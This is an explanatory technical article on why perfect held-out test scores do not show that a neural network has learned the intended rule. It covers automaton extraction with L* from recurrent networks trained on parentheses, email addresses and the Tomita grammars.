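# Detecting brittle rule-learning in neural networks beyond held-out accuracy

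## What a test score can and cannot show about a learned rule

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the program's answers fit a set of examples. Developers then usually judge the network by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. A high score shows that the network has done more than memorise, but not which rule it follows. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have looked for ways to identify that rule. Some extract a small machine that imitates the network, others search for inputs on which it fails, and others examine its internal states or trace the calculation inside it.

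Suppose the task is to recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, such as 01, 0011 and 000111. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compare two rules. One checks the whole pattern, and the other is a list that accepts only 01 and 0011. The two rules agree on all 31 strings of 0s and 1s with at most four symbols (counting the empty string), so both will score 100% on any test built from those strings, however large. They first disagree on 000111, and the list wrongly rejects that string and every longer one that fits the pattern.

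Longer test strings do not automatically help. Of the 1,048,576 strings with twenty symbols, only one is ten 0s followed by ten 1s. A tester who draws 2,000 of these strings at random has about a 0.2% chance of drawing it, so the list will almost certainly score 100% again, as will a rule that rejects everything.

The intended rule is the function that the makers want the network to compute on all inputs, including untested ones. A brittle rule is a learned rule that matches the intended rule on the training distribution but differs from it elsewhere, as the two-entry list does. Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same process as the training data and out-of-distribution otherwise.

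### What 2,000 correct answers prove

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) trained a network to recognise simple email addresses. The network made no mistakes on 2,000 test items but still accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign, so its perfect score did not show that it had learned the rule.

If a network makes no errors on $n$ items drawn independently from the test distribution, the 95% upper bound on its error rate $p$ over that distribution is about $3/n$. This is known as the rule of three. The chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^n$, and the bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance equals 5%. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/n$, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For 2,000 items, the bound is about 0.15%, or one error in 670 inputs.

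Few evaluations report error bars, and the usual kind doesn't work for a perfect score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the usual standard error, $\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/N}$ for a measured accuracy $\hat\theta$ on $N$ items, is zero when every answer is right. The interval then shrinks to a point, as if the true accuracy were certain to be 100%. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson score interval, an older formula that still gives reasonable intervals when accuracy is at or near 0% or 100%. For 2,000 correct answers out of 2,000, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval allows an error rate of up to 0.19%. This limit is slightly higher than the one from the rule of three because the two-sided interval allots half of its 5% to the other side.

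Both calculations assume that the items are independent. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of reading tests with several questions about one passage, where a model tends to miss several questions together if the passage is hard for it. Two thousand strings that a program generated from fifty templates may carry little more information than fifty independent strings.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test items. This condition can easily fail, as in a case that Weiss and colleagues recount from Gorman and Sproat (2016). Gorman and Sproat trained a network on number normalisation (roughly, writing numerals out as words), and it made no errors on a development set of 2.2 million items. By the rule of three, its error rate should be below about 1.4 in a million, so we would expect at most a third of an error in another 240,000 items. On a blind test set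 of that size, the network made occasional errors, at a rate below one in 10,000. Several errors would be surprising if the two sets were equivalent samples, so either their make-up differed or the first set was no longer an independent check because the developers had used it.

### Why finite data leave the rule open

More data would tighten the bound but would not show which rule the network has learned. There are 128 strings of seven binary digits. If the data give the correct labels for 64 of them, the other 64 can still be labelled in $2^{64}$ ways, so about 18 billion billion rules fit the data. If strings can be any length, infinitely many rules fit, because changing a fitting rule's answer on any one string outside the sample produces another rule that fits.

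In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked whether an endless supply of examples would do better. Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, describes a learner that receives one piece of information at a time about an unknown language and guesses the language after each. A language here is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. The learner succeeds if, after some finite time, its guesses stop changing and are correct. Gold compared two ways of presenting the language. A "text" lists only strings that belong to the language, while an "informant" lists all strings and labels each as in or out.

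No learner succeeds from a text even on the regular languages, those that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. Suppose the unknown language might be the set of all strings of 0s, or any finite collection of them. A learner that never guesses the infinite set fails if that set is the language. If it guesses the infinite set after seeing, say, 0, 00 and 000, the teacher can repeat those three strings until the learner switches to the finite collection, then present longer strings until it guesses the infinite set again. The teacher can continue this way forever, so the learner never settles on an answer.

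With an informant, the learner can find the right rule by going through all candidates in a fixed order and keeping the first one that fits, because each wrong candidate ahead of the right one will eventually conflict with a labelled string. Gold showed that this works for a much wider class of languages than the regular ones. But the learner can never confirm that it has found the right rule, since the next string may refute its current guess. A labelled test set is a finite part of what an informant would supply, so a network that passes it follows one of the many rules consistent with the strings so far. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification.

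### The case for trusting the score

None of this need trouble someone whose network will only meet inputs like the tested ones. An error on a string that never arrives costs nothing. Learning theory supports this position, and it does so without identifying the rule. In a standard result that Yang and colleagues restate, a learner picks the shortest rule that fits $n$ independent training examples. If the intended rule takes $k$ bits to write down, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the chosen rule's error rate on fresh examples from the same source is at most

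$$\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.7%. The guarantee holds even if the learner picked a different rule from the intended one.

Testers can also make a test more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast how often GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, would misbehave after release, across 20 categories of misbehaviour. The forecasts, based on simulated user conversations, were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. They also predicted which misbehaviours would become more or less common better than a set of prompts on which earlier models had failed. Tests that resemble use are therefore worth having, though a factor of five is a wide margin for anyone who needs a firm limit on the rate of misbehaviour.

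The argument fails when use is much larger or more varied than the test, which is how *PosteriorBench* (2026) describes the deployment of language models. If a failure occurs once in a million requests, a test of 2,000 requests will miss it 99.8% of the time, but a billion requests will contain about a thousand instances. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about a model that behaves safely in a small trial but gives out dangerous information somewhere among billions of queries. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest of those probabilities. The forecasts held up for up to a thousand times more queries than the test contained. When a rare error would do serious harm, the in-distribution error rate therefore still matters, but a test of ordinary size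 with no failures cannot establish that the rate is low enough.

Another defence of the test score is that training may favour simple rules among the many that fit the data, and simple rules may be the ones that extend correctly. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, present good evidence that training favours simple rules. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 seven-digit binary strings and tested them on the rest. A learner that picks at random among the $2^{64}$ rules that fit the training data does no better than chance. The networks did far better when the target was simple, because the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a given rule falls roughly exponentially as the rule's complexity rises. This offsets the exponential growth in the number of complex rules.

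Mingard and colleagues found that networks with a weaker bias toward simplicity did markedly worse on simple targets, while all the networks did poorly on very complex ones. Averaged over every possible target, no learner has an advantage. A bias toward simplicity therefore helps to the extent that the intended rule is simple, which depends on the task.

It also has to be simpler than its rivals. The two-entry list at the start can be shorter than a procedure for comparing two counts, so a learner biased toward short rules may choose the list. Yang and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in networks that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions and write out every intermediate step. The written-out solutions in training ran to at most 595 tokens (the units of text a language model reads). The networks answered 99.6 to 100% of new expressions within that range correctly. Accuracy was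 79% on solutions up to a quarter longer and 6 to 11% beyond twice the training length, about what guessing among ten digits would give. A network of the same design that saw only the current subproblem still answered 92.4% correctly at three to five times the training length.

The collapse in accuracy on long inputs does not by itself prove that the network learned a shortcut, because long inputs are unfamiliar in other ways too. Comparing the two networks gives stronger evidence. From the same solved examples, the network that saw less of the text learned a rule that extends to long inputs, while the network with the fuller view learned one that does not. One possible shortcut is to copy an earlier value that is still visible and happens to equal the answer in the training examples.

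More training data can lead a network to replace a shortcut with the intended rule, but still more data can lead it to a rule that may fail in new settings. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as if it minimised a total number of bits: those needed to describe its rule, plus a penalty per example for imperfect predictions. As an invented example, suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and has a penalty of 0.1 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and has a penalty of 0.01. The shortcut has the lower total until the training set reaches 10,000 examples, and after that the intended rule does. A third rule, which exploits every quirk of the places where the data came from, takes 10,000 bits and has no penalty. It has the lowest total beyond 900,000 examples, but it may fail on data from a new place.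 Marty and colleagues therefore call simplicity bias a "double-edged sword". In their tests on images of handwritten digits, with misleading colours and watermarks added, networks followed the predicted sequence.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* reverses the argument from simplicity. It argues that if engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, a simple solution that passes a held-out test is more likely to be a shortcut than a correct rule. This seems right for problems like general image recognition, but it has much less force for tasks such as matching parentheses, where a short correct rule is known to exist.

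### Languages, machines and states

A brittle rule is easiest to recognise when the intended rule is exact, as it is in tasks that ask whether a string belongs to a formal language. A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, and a network that accepts or rejects strings defines one even if nobody can describe it. The simplest machines that accept or reject strings are deterministic finite automata, or DFAs. A DFA has a finite set of states, including one starting state and some accepting states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. For example, a DFA with two states can recognise the strings with an even number of 1s by changing state at every 1 and ignoring every 0.

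*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) gives a compact statement of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which describes what a machine needs to remember about the part of a string it has already read. Call two prefixes $u$ and $v$ equivalent for a language if, for every continuation $w$, the string $uw$ belongs to the language exactly when $vw$ does. Some DFA recognises the language if and only if its prefixes fall into finitely many groups of equivalent ones, and the smallest such DFA has one state for each group. So two prefixes lead to the same state in the smallest DFA exactly when they allow the same continuations.

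In the language of strings with an even number of 1s, the prefixes 1 and 111 lead to the same state, since both need an odd number of further 1s. The prefixes 1 and 11 lead to different states, because adding a 1 to each gives 11, which is in the language, and 111, which is not. For the balanced strings 01, 0011, 000111 and so on, the prefixes 0, 00 and 000 all need different endings. There are infinitely many such prefixes, so no DFA recognises that language, although one with six states recognises the two-entry list.

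A test that looks one step ahead will miss the difference between two states when only a longer continuation separates them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. The states are the positions on the board and the symbols are the moves. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full and the legality of the next move therefore rarely depends on the position.

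Most experiments on learned rules use one of two network designs. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers called its state vector. After each symbol, it computes a new vector from the old one and the symbol it just read. A final component turns the last vector into a decision. This resembles a DFA, but the state vector can take a practically unlimited number of values. A transformer, the design behind current language models, uses a mechanism called attention to draw on any of the symbols so far at each step, rather than carrying a single running state. To compare a transformer with an automaton, a researcher usually has to work out which prefixes the transformer treats alike, from its answers or from the numbers inside it.

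Three questions help in judging any method that goes beyond the test score:

- With what does the researcher compare the network? It may be an exact rule, a partial description such as a list of legal moves, a second network, or only an expectation about what should matter.
- What access does the method need? Some methods use nothing but the network's answers to chosen inputs, while others require its output probabilities, its internal numbers or the chance to retrain it.
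- What does a clean result prove? As Fica and Otop note, no general procedure can decide whether a program and an automaton accept the same strings, so practical checks approximate. When such a check finds no disagreement, the result depends on where it searched and for how long.

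## Parentheses and email addresses: automata extracted from recurrent networks with perfect test scores

One way to find out which rule a network follows is automaton extraction, which means writing down the language the network defines as a DFA that a person can compare with the intended rule. Weiss and colleagues do this with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown DFA from answers to questions about it. They get the answers from a trained recurrent network.

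### How L* learns a DFA by asking questions

L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a particular string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA accepts exactly the strings in the language. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a string on which the DFA and the language disagree. Gold's learner received only labelled strings, so it could never confirm that its guess was right. L* can stop when it receives a truthful "yes" to an equivalence query, because that confirms its DFA is correct.

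The learner records the answers to its membership queries in an observation table. Each row stands for a prefix and each column for an ending, and each cell shows whether the prefix followed by the ending belongs to the language. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, whether two prefixes lead to the same state depends on the answers for all possible endings, but the table includes only a small sample of them. The learner therefore treats two prefixes with matching rows as leading to the same state until a new column makes the rows differ.

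One example is the language of strings with an even number of 1s. The learner starts with one prefix and one ending, both empty. The empty string contains no 1s, so the answer is "accept". To find where the automaton goes after each symbol, the learner then tests the prefixes 0 and 1. The answer for 0 is "accept", which matches the row of the empty prefix, so reading a 0 leads back to the starting state. The answer for 1 is "reject". No earlier prefix has that row, so reading a 1 must lead to a new state.

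A table is closed when every one-symbol extension of a listed prefix has the same row as some listed prefix. This table is not closed yet. The learner closes it by adding 1 to the list and trying the extensions 10 and 11:

| Prefix | Answer with the empty ending | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | starting state |
| 1 | reject | second state |
| 0 | accept | same state as the empty prefix |
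| 10 | reject | same state as 1 |
| 11 | accept | same state as the empty prefix |

The learner now turns each distinct row into a state and reads the transitions off the table. The result, called the hypothesis, is the two-state DFA that changes state at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0. The learner used five membership queries to build it, and an equivalence query would confirm it.

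If some DFA recognises the language and all the answers are correct, L* always ends with the smallest such DFA. It runs in time polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

### What one wrong answer does to the automaton

Now suppose a network has learned this rule but also accepts the single string 1000, which it should reject because it contains one 1. None of the five queries above involves that string, so the learner proposes the same two-state DFA. The DFA and the network disagree on only one string out of infinitely many, and a correct answer to the equivalence query must include that string.

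The learner then uses endings of the counterexample as new columns. Versions of L* differ in which endings they add. With all of them, the table separates seven prefixes:

| Prefix | empty | 0 | 00 | 000 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 1 | reject | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| 10 | reject | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| 100 | reject | accept | reject | reject | accept |
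| 1000 | accept | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| 01 | reject | reject | reject | reject | accept |

All seven rows differ, so the smallest DFA for this network has seven states instead of two. The states for 0 and 01 track whether the number of 1s is even or odd. The other five only track how much of the string 1000 has been read, in case that is the whole input. The full table, including the extensions that give the transitions, has 75 cells, compared with five for the faultless network.

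For this language, one wrong string of $n$ symbols adds $n+1$ states, so a single mistake on a string of 20 symbols produces a DFA with 23 states. Mistakes on unrelated strings each add a separate chain of states. L* fits every answer exactly and cannot treat any as noise, so if a network has failed to generalise and makes thousands of scattered mistakes, its automaton will grow very large.

L* gives two prefixes different rows only if, with some ending added to both, the network accepts one string and rejects the other. It therefore never proposes more states than the smallest DFA for the network's language has. If the intended rule needs two states and L* proposes seven, the network follows some other rule, even if nobody has yet found a string it misclassifies.

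A network can yield a small automaton and still have learned the wrong rule. In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud trained a network to accept strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. It classified 83% of strings correctly, and half of the strings it accepted should have been rejected. A network that accepted every string of even length would get the same scores. The extracted automaton agreed with the network on every string in the comparison and had four states, as many as the intended rule needs.

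### Approximating the equivalence query

A network can answer a membership query by classifying the string. Equivalence queries are much harder, because the network's state vector has too many possible values to list and compare with the states of the hypothesis.

Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by building a second, rougher automaton from the network's state vectors. They divide the space of possible vectors into regions and treat each region as one state. Older extraction methods also did this, but fixed the regions in advance with a grid or a clustering algorithm. Weiss and colleagues start with a single region and split it only when they find a reason to.

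The search reads strings from the shortest upwards. For each string, it looks up the region that contains the network's state vector and the state that the hypothesis has reached. It records which hypothesis state goes with each region. When a string leads to a region that the search has already explored, the search does not extend that string any further, and this keeps the exploration finite. It can run into two kinds of conflict:

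- The network accepts a string that the hypothesis rejects, or the reverse. That string is a counterexample, and the search returns it to L*.
- Two strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis. L* only proposes minimal DFAs, so some ending $s$ separates those two states, and the hypothesis gives different answers for $w_1s$ and $w_2s$. The rough automaton gives the same answer for both. At least one of the two automata must be wrong, so the search runs both strings through the network.

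In the second case, if the network contradicts the hypothesis on either string, that string is a counterexample. If the network agrees with the hypothesis on both, the region contains state vectors that behave differently. The search then splits the region with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. Each split adds one region, and the exploration starts again. If the exploration finishes without a conflict, the method accepts the hypothesis as the network's automaton.

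When several counterexamples are available, the search returns the shortest. Long ones often made the automaton much larger without making it describe other strings any better.

If the space started as a single region, this check would pass almost any automaton. Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split along about ten dimensions at once, which produces roughly a thousand regions. They also supply a few strings to try as counterexamples, such as one that the network accepts and one that it rejects. When they removed these measures in an extended version of the paper, the method typically accepted automata with about two states for languages that need five or ten. In most groups of networks, these automata agreed with the networks on only 54 to 75% of strings.

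Every counterexample the search returns is real, because the network has classified the string. But agreement between the two automata does not prove that either is equivalent to the network. For example, suppose that in the network that wrongly accepts 1000, the state vectors after 1 and after 10 fall in the same region. Both strings also lead to the same state of the two-state hypothesis, so there is no conflict, and the search does not extend 10. If no other conflict forces a split, the search accepts the hypothesis without ever reading 1000.

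Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, points out that different active learning algorithms would all return the same model if the equivalence check found every counterexample. The quality of the extracted automaton therefore depends much more on the equivalence check than on the learning algorithm.

### Small languages

Weiss and colleagues used two common designs of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both contain extra components that control how much of the old state vector the network retains at each step. The researchers trained each network until it classified all its training strings correctly, and kept only those that also scored at least 99.9% on a further set of random strings, with up to 1,000 strings for each of ten lengths between 1 and 28.

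The first experiments used the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of 0s and 1s that are a common benchmark. None needs an automaton with more than five states. The method recovered the exact grammar from each of the seven networks in under two seconds.

Next they generated 54 random DFAs with five or ten states over alphabets of three or five letters, trained a network on each, and allowed 30 seconds per extraction. In 36 of the 54 runs, the method accepted a DFA that recognized exactly the target language. The equivalence check is approximate, so this is good evidence but not proof that those networks had learned the intended rule.

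In one LSTM run, the check wrongly accepted a two-state automaton when the target needed five. The three automata in that group agreed with their networks on about 93% of ten-letter strings on average. If the other two matched their networks perfectly, the faulty one agreed on about 79%. Weiss and colleagues suggest a finer first split for such cases, but someone has to notice the problem first, for instance by comparing the automaton with the network on random strings.

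Other runs produced automata that were too large. The method had extracted 150 states from one GRU trained on a five-state target when time ran out. The automata from these runs still agreed with their networks on more than 99.8% of the strings in every comparison. By the counting argument above, the GRU that yielded 150 states cannot have learned its target exactly, but its errors must be rare or confined to unusual strings.

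The extended version repeats the experiment with 180 networks and shows the same pattern. One group of ten GRUs had an average test accuracy that rounded to 100%. Their target languages needed ten states, but the extracted automata had 23.3 on average. At least some of these networks therefore followed a rule other than the intended one.

### Parentheses

The next task was to recognise balanced parentheses. The strings contain the 26 lowercase letters and the two parentheses, and a string is valid if every opening parenthesis has its own closing one later on. The letters don't affect validity. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU on about 44,600 strings and an LSTM on about 44,800, with parentheses nested up to 11 deep. They made invalid strings by slightly altering valid ones. Both networks classified every training string correctly.

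As with the balanced strings of 0s and 1s, no DFA can recognise this language, but a DFA can handle nesting up to a fixed depth. For the GRU, the search returned the counterexample (()), then ((())), then the same pattern with four pairs, and so on. After each counterexample, L* produced an automaton that handled one more level. Each search took between one and eleven seconds.

This continued up to depth eight. The next counterexample was an unbalanced string, with a letter v among deeply nested parentheses, that the GRU accepted. It had only about 20 symbols, while the training strings had up to 73, so unfamiliar length did not cause the failure. L* then proposed a more complicated automaton that resembled the earlier ones but no longer described balanced parentheses to any depth.

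The LSTM's results suggest why the GRU may have failed at that point. The last automaton extracted from the LSTM handled nesting to depth eight and agreed with the network on 99.98% of its training strings. The LSTM classified all of those strings correctly, so any valid string with deeper nesting must be among the 0.02% on which they disagreed. The training data reached depth 11, but at most about ten valid strings went beyond depth eight, so the LSTM had very little from which to learn about deeper nesting. If the GRU's training data were similar, its first known error came at about the depth where its examples ran out.

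The 99.98% figure also shows a weakness of measuring agreement on training strings. The automaton is wrong about every valid string with more than eight levels, but it scores almost perfectly because the sample contains few such strings. Fidelity, the agreement between an extracted automaton and its network, depends on the test distribution just as held-out accuracy does.

The search found no error in the LSTM before the 400-second limit, but this does not mean the LSTM had learned the rule. Even if a network handled parentheses perfectly at every depth, the extraction would keep adding levels until time ran out.

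Weiss and colleagues later adapted the method to networks that predict the next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting strings. They count a string as accepted if the network gives each of its symbols, and then the end of the string, at least some minimum probability. They trained a GRU to predict the next symbol on 50,000 correct strings with three kinds of brackets. The first 24 automata they extracted described correct nesting of limited depth, and the last of these had 26 states. The next automaton had 47 states, and they used it to find the string [([a]]), which the GRU accepts although a square bracket closes while a round one is still open. Whether the GRU accepts a string depends on the minimum probability, which was 1% here.

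### Email addresses

The clearest failures came from networks with perfect scores on both training and test strings. One was the email network that wrongly accepts 25.net. It is an LSTM with an alphabet of 38 symbols (the lowercase letters, the digits, @ and the full stop). A valid address starts with a letter, continues with letters or digits up to an @ sign, then has at least one letter or digit before ending in .com, .net or .co. followed by two letters. The LSTM classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly.

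Weiss and colleagues gave the search one valid address to start from, and it then returned seven counterexamples, finding each in less than ten seconds. The LSTM had correctly rejected four of them, such as @@y.net, so these only showed that the current hypothesis was wrong. The other three were errors of the network. Besides 25.net, it accepted 5x.nem and 2hs.net, which have no @ sign either. (The starting address, 0@m.com, begins with a digit, which the pattern that Weiss and colleagues print does not allow. The three errors are errors whether or not a leading digit is valid.)

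L* proposed a 134-state automaton after 178 seconds and had not finished the next one when the 400 seconds ran out. The 134-state automaton was hardly better than guessing on the training strings, so it is useless as a description of the LSTM. It still shows that the LSTM learned the wrong rule, since the intended pattern needs only 13 states.

Two other networks with perfect scores failed in a similar way. One was an LSTM trained to recognize strings in which the digits 1 to 5 all appear in order, with repeats allowed and letters scattered among them. The other was a GRU trained to recognize simple lists, in which commas separate the items and square brackets enclose the whole list. Each network was trained on 20,000 strings and tested on 2,000.

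| Task | A string wrongly accepted | States needed for the intended rule | States in the last automaton | Its agreement with the network on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 25.net | 13 | 134 | close to chance |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order | aca11 | 7 | 118 | 100% |
| Simple lists | [S, | 6 | 441 | 100% |

In the digit task, L* proposed the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds. The search took another 85 seconds to find that the network accepts aca11, which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. Anyone who had set a one-minute limit would have concluded that the network had learned the rule. Later counterexamples showed no obvious pattern in the network's mistakes. It also accepts blw11 and pgl11 but correctly rejects dnm11 and bzm11.

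None of this contradicts the test scores, since two thousand correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 0.15% on strings like those in the test. Weiss and colleagues made some of their invalid addresses by changing, moving, adding or deleting up to nine characters of valid ones. Deleting the first three characters of ab@25.net leaves 25.net, so their procedure could have produced this string, but evidently it did so too rarely for training to correct the error or for the test to reveal it.

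Gorman and Sproat's *Minimally Supervised Number Normalization* reported an earlier sign of the problem in 2016. Their network turned numerals into Russian number words, which change with case and gender. Its rare errors on a blind test gave the wrong number in correct grammar, such as reading 9801 as 9701 with all the endings right. A listener would notice a wrong ending and still understand the number, but would have no reason to doubt a fluent sentence with the wrong number in it. The specific errors varied between training runs.

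Gorman and Sproat took their training answers from a system with a hand-built grammar and used numbers no higher than one million, so someone could have compared the network with the grammar on every input. They warn, though, that such grammars often contain hidden errors. When strings can be any length, no search can compare them all, so the result depends on how the search chooses which strings to test.

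### Why random sampling missed the errors

The obvious alternative is to answer equivalence queries by drawing random strings and comparing the hypothesis with the network on each. This needs no access to the network's internal states and often works. Weiss and colleagues report that random sampling alone recovered all seven Tomita grammars, in about ten seconds each, and many of the random languages.

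Random sampling did much worse on parentheses and email addresses. Weiss and colleagues drew up to 1,000 random strings of each length, starting with the shortest, with the same limit of 400 seconds. On the parentheses GRU, they found two counterexamples and reached a nesting depth of two, while the other method reached eight. On the LSTM, they reached a depth of three. On the email network, they found nothing beyond the valid address they had supplied. Random sampling did not uncover any errors in these networks.

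The string 25.net is one of $38^6$, or about 3 billion, six-character strings over the email alphabet. A random sample of 1,000 has about a one in three million chance of including it. Even if the network wrongly accepted all 1,296 strings made of two letters or digits followed by .net, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all 99.96% of the time. Valid addresses are also rare among random strings, so a hypothesis that rejects everything gives the same answer as the network on almost every draw.

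The search through regions finds better candidates by looking for two prefixes that share a region but lead to different states of the hypothesis. It tests both prefixes with an ending that the hypothesis accepts after one and rejects after the other. The strings it tests are therefore short and close to the boundaries of the network's rule, where mistakes are more likely to appear.

It still looks for disagreements between the network and the hypothesis, many of which are not network errors. In the list task, eight of the thirteen counterexamples it generated were real errors, and the other five only corrected the automaton. If the intended rule is available as a DFA, a search can target errors directly. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a search for strings the network wrongly accepts. Whenever L* proposes a DFA, the search first compares it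 with the intended one, which is easy because both are finite. If the proposed DFA accepts a string that the intended one rejects, the search runs that string through the network. If the network accepts it too, that is an error. Otherwise, the string goes back to L* as a counterexample. The search has to compare the proposed DFA with the network only when it finds no such string. In the experiments, this method found misclassified strings faster than random sampling or extracting an automaton first and checking it afterwards.

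### Where extraction breaks down

Extraction gives a readable description only when the network's language is close to one that a small DFA recognises. A DFA for parentheses nested up to depth $d$ needs $d+2$ states, one for each number of open parentheses from 0 to $d$ and one for strings that can no longer become valid. A DFA can therefore match a network up to any chosen depth but can't express the general rule. Yellin and Weiss (2021) have since used the series of automata from such an extraction to infer a context-free grammar, which can describe unlimited nesting.

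Networks that make many mistakes cause the opposite problem, because the automaton L* builds has to account for every mistake. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from 40 networks that had learned their languages badly, with average test accuracies between 74 and 79%. None of the extractions finished. With a limit of 50 seconds, the automata had between 113 and 141 states on average and agreed with the networks on 76 to 86% of ten-letter strings. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, they had between 728 and 830 states, but agreement rose only to between 81 and 89%.

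Filling the observation table took almost all of that time. An equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, while in every 1,000-second run at least one revision of the hypothesis took more than 314 seconds. A faster learner would help, and Weiss and colleagues suggest TTT, a later algorithm.

Long counterexamples also make the table grow. For the GRU trained on three kinds of brackets, Weiss and colleagues also searched for counterexamples among strings generated by the network itself. They found the first in under a second, and it had 57 symbols. L* was still processing it when the 400 seconds ran out, without producing another automaton.

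A time-out is therefore weaker evidence than a large automaton or a string that the network misclassifies. Some correct rules need many states. Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested one language made up of the strings whose fifth symbol from the end is a 1. A DFA needs 32 states to recognise it, because it has to remember the last five symbols. Their LSTM classified 99% of strings correctly, but after ten seconds the extraction had reached only 28 states, and the automaton agreed with the network on 68% of strings. Most of that disagreement came from the unfinished extraction.

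## The Tomita grammars: whether an extracted automaton describes the network

When an extracted automaton differs from the intended rule, the network may have learned a different rule or the extraction may be inaccurate. An automaton can also match the intended rule when the network does not, which is easier to overlook. Researchers have found both cases in work on the Tomita grammars, the seven benchmark languages mentioned above, which Tomita published in 1982. The smallest DFA for each language is known, so researchers can compare it with the extracted automaton and the network.

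| Grammar | Strings it accepts | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | 10, repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s directly before an odd run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any run may be empty | 5 |

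The grammars differ in how hard they are to learn. Grammar 1 accepts one string of each length, so a network that rejects everything is right on 1,023 of the 1,024 ten-symbol strings. Under grammars 5 and 6, changing any single symbol of a valid string makes it invalid, so a network must track every symbol.

### Reading an automaton off the state vectors

L* builds an automaton from the network's answers. An older recipe, which Omlin and Giles used in 1996, builds it from the state vectors:

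1. Run the trained network on a set of strings and record its state vector after every symbol.
2. Divide the vectors into groups and treat each group as a state. Quantisation does this by cutting the range of each component into bins. With one cut at 0.5, the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) falls into the group (1, 0, 0). A common alternative is k-means, which sorts the vectors into $K$ clusters around central points. The researcher chooses $K$.
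3. For each group and each symbol, count which groups the next vectors fall into. Keep the most frequent destination and discard the rest.
4. Merge states that no continuation can tell apart, using a standard minimisation algorithm.

With one cut per component, quantisation produces $2^N$ possible groups for $N$ components, or about a billion for 30, which is why many researchers prefer k-means. The third step loses information under either method. If 95 of the 100 vectors in a group go to one group after a 0 and five go elsewhere, the automaton sends all 100 to the first. The five may be noise or the network's mistakes.

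Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the recipe with k-means on second-order networks, which multiply each component of the state vector by the input. They trained ten networks on each grammar and extracted an automaton from each network for every number of clusters $K$ from 3 to 15. All the networks scored 100% on test strings of 3 to 15 symbols. On average, 75% of the extractions gave a correct automaton, ranging from 50% on grammar 3 to 100% on grammar 1. Many failures came from small values of $K$, since three clusters cannot represent five states.

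An automaton counts as "correct" here if it classified every test string correctly. The automata that Wang and colleagues show for grammars 3, 4 and 7 have six, five and seven states, one or two more than the grammars need. The extra states enforce the minimum length of the training strings, so these automata reject some very short strings that the grammars accept. So an automaton, like a network, can get a perfect test score with a wrong rule.

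A second study, *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), compared five network designs with about the same number of weights. On grammars 5 and 6, only the second-order networks and a design that approximates them (multiplicative integration, or MI) yielded correct automata. LSTMs, GRUs and the simple Elman network (which has no gates) did not, although all had fitted their training strings perfectly.

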